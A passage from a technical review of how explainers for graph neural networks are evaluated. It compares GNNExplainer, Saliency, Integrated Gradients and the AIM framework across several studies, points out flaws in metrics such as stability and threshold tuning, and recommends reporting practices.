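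They wrongly attribute GNNExplainer's weakness to random perturbations and a lack of access to the inside of the model. GNNExplainer adjusts its mask by gradient descent through the network. A more likely reason is that it looks for sufficient edges, whereas pertinence rewards necessary ones.

The stability measure can also mislead, because it can be high even when edges are ranked at random. Suppose an explainer gives every edge a score of 0.5 plus random variation with a standard deviation of 0.03. Two such sets of scores have a stability of about 0.96, and under the guidelines of Nerini and colleagues, 0.95 is good enough for regulatory reporting. This could explain why GNNExplainer scored 0.96 to 0.99 for edges although Kosan and colleagues found low overlaps, but whether its masks were this flat is unknown, and the two studies used different tasks. Anyone who shows users the top ten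 edges should still measure the overlap of the top ten.

Effective compactness has a smaller flaw. If a receptive field has five edges and deleting all of them never changes the prediction, the score is 5, which looks better than the score of 20 for a prediction that changes after 20 deletions. A paper should report these failures separately.

### What AIM measures

AIM, the framework in *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, is mainly for comparing models, including ones with built-in explanations. Two of its ten metrics compare explanations with reference explanations. Five assess explanations of single predictions: sufficiency, necessity, robustness to changed node features, robustness to changed edges, and consistency between runs. The other three apply only to models that learn explicit concepts, such as typical subgraphs, and test whether changing a concept changes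 the explanations and whether the concepts overlap.

The robustness tests keep an altered graph only if the network still predicts the same class. This is better than just adding noise, because an explanation should change when the prediction does. All the models had low consistency, especially on real data.

However, AIM tries nine thresholds and keeps the one that gives the best agreement with the reference or, if there is no reference, the highest sum of sufficiency and necessity. The same metrics are then calculated at that threshold, so their scores are biased upwards. In BA-2Motifs, five of the 25 nodes belong to the motif, so an explanation that marks every node has a Jaccard index of 5/25 = 0.20. GNNExplainer scored no better than this on a graph attention network (0.20) and only slightly better on GIN (0.25). Integrated Gradients reached 0.50 on the same GIN.

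### Why the rankings conflict

| Study | Task | What it measures | Best explainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amara and colleagues | Node classification, synthetic | Motif agreement, characterization score | PageRank |
| Amara and colleagues | Node classification, public real graphs | Characterization score, ten edges | Saliency |
| Amara and colleagues | Fraud detection | Characterization score, ten edges | GNNExplainer |
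| Longa and colleagues | Node classification, synthetic | Plausibility, sufficiency | GNNExplainer, on average |
| Longa and colleagues | Graph classification, synthetic | Plausibility, fidelity | SubgraphX, on average |
| Kosan and colleagues | Graph classification, mostly molecules and social networks | Sufficiency at several sizes | RCExplainer, GNNExplainer |
| Nerini and colleagues | Node and edge tasks | Pertinence, effective compactness | Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients |

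Some of the conflict between studies arises because they tested different explainers. Nerini and colleagues included only explainers that handle all the task types in their study, score both edges and features, and have an open-source licence. These criteria excluded PGExplainer and SubgraphX, so the study's results don't contradict SubgraphX's lead in graph classification.

Much of the disagreement about GNNExplainer comes from differences in metrics. It scores well on sufficiency, which is close to what it optimises, and badly on tests that delete the edges it selects. Its success on the eBay graph is also consistent with its high feature pertinence, since features matter a good deal in that graph.

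The results for Saliency are harder to reconcile. Amara and colleagues ranked it above Integrated Gradients on real graphs, and Nerini and colleagues found the reverse. The type of metric can't fully explain this, because Saliency did well on necessity in the first study, and pertinence also tests what happens when edges are removed. One difference is that Amara and colleagues derived both methods' edge scores from node scores. Another may be the sign of the gradient. An ordinary edge has a weight of 1, so its Input×Gradient score equals its gradient. Saliency usually takes the gradient's absolute value, so it gives high ranks to edges that count strongly against the prediction, and deleting those edges raises the output.

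Datasets with the same name can differ too. The version of BA-Shapes used by Nerini and colleagues consists of separate small graphs in which every node has its own identifying feature, while the original is one graph without features. Explanation size also varies. One study uses ten edges, another uses a range of sizes, and a third uses as many edges as it takes to change the prediction. Nobody has scored one set of explanations under all of these protocols, so it isn't known how much each difference contributes.

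### Reporting a comparison

A useful comparison involves training several networks of each architecture, running each stochastic explainer several times on every network, and reporting the variation between runs separately from the variation between networks. A user can average the masks to reduce the variation between runs, but the variation between networks will remain.

Explainers should also be tested on the same networks and graphs, so that readers can compare them case by case. Suppose explainer A scores 0.90, 0.70, 0.85, 0.65 and 0.90 on five networks, and B scores 0.84, 0.66, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.85. A is ahead on every network, by 0.04 to 0.06. Reporting only the averages (0.80 and 0.75) and standard deviations (both more than 0.1) would make the explainers look about equal, because the differences between networks cause the large spread.

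Every table should include a random ranking as a baseline, scored by the same code as the explainers. Tables for node classification should also include Distance and PageRank as baselines. Wherever the experimenter tunes the cut-off, the table should also include an explanation that marks the whole graph. Results for each class, and for correct and wrong predictions, should be in separate rows.

Plotting two measures against each other is more informative than naming one winner. The explainers worth considering are on the Pareto front, where no other explainer is at least as good on both measures and better on one. In the edge-classification results of Nerini and colleagues, Input×Gradient has an edge pertinence of 0.83 and takes 0.02 seconds, while Integrated Gradients has 0.84 and takes 0.73 seconds. Both are on the front, but Integrated Gradients takes about 36 times as long for a gain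 of 0.01, far below the reported standard deviation of 0.25. GNNExplainer, at 0.54 and 1.75 seconds, is not on the front, but it might be if one axis showed sufficiency instead.
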